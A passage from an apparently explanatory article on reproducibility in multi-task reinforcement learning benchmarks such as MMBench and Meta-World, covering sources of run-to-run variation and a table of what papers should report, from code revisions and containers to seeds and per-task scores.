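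Other sources of variation are harder to remove. MMBench runs its simulators asynchronously, and the order in which they finish can depend on how busy the processor is. If that order affects which experience the agent sees first, two runs with the same seed will diverge. Graphics cards can also add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Forcing everything into a fixed order would slow a large run, so exact repetition may not be worth it.

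Running the same seed twice shows whether a run can be repeated exactly. If the two curves differ, researchers can report this and treat the seeds as labels for separate runs. A container such as MMBench's Docker image doesn't solve this problem, since a seed missing from the code would still be missing inside the container.

### What to report for hundreds of tasks

A suite of 200 tasks from ten sources has far more settings than Meta-World, and a mistake in one domain can go unnoticed in the average. Most of what a reader needs for a comparison takes little storage. Five methods with ten runs each on 200 tasks produce 10,000 final scores, which fit in a small text file. A network of 20 million weights takes about 80 megabytes at four bytes per weight. Hansen and colleagues already provide a Docker image, more than 200 trained networks, the demonstrations and a learning curve for every task.

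The table lists what a paper on such a suite should report, and the failure that each item would prevent.

| What to report | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The version of the suite and of its rewards, with the exact code revision | Comparing scores from different rewards, as in MOORE's 16.9-point lead over Soft Modularization |
| A container with every simulator and library | Scores that nobody can check because the software has disappeared, as probably happened with PCGrad |
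| The exact name of every task, including any removed | Averages over different tasks under one name, as with Shelf Place and the tenth task of MT10 |
| Episode length, action repeat, goal positions and any reward processing | Mistaking an easier or harder version of a task for a better or worse agent |
| Steps per task and in total, stating whether they count decisions or simulator steps, plus any demonstrations | Reading 2 million steps in total as more practice than 1.5 million per task |
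| The score of every task in every run, and when the researchers measured it | Averages that nobody can recalculate after a task is dropped, and peak scores passing for final ones |
| Trained checkpoints | Having to train an agent again to test it with longer episodes or new goals |
| The number of settings tried for each method, and the tasks used to choose them | A new method beating a baseline that nobody tuned, such as the default PPO |
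| Whether each baseline score is copied, rerun or retuned | A copied number passing for a result under the paper's own rules |
| The seeds, and whether repeating one gives the same run | Searching for a bug in a new method when the difference comes from unseeded randomness |
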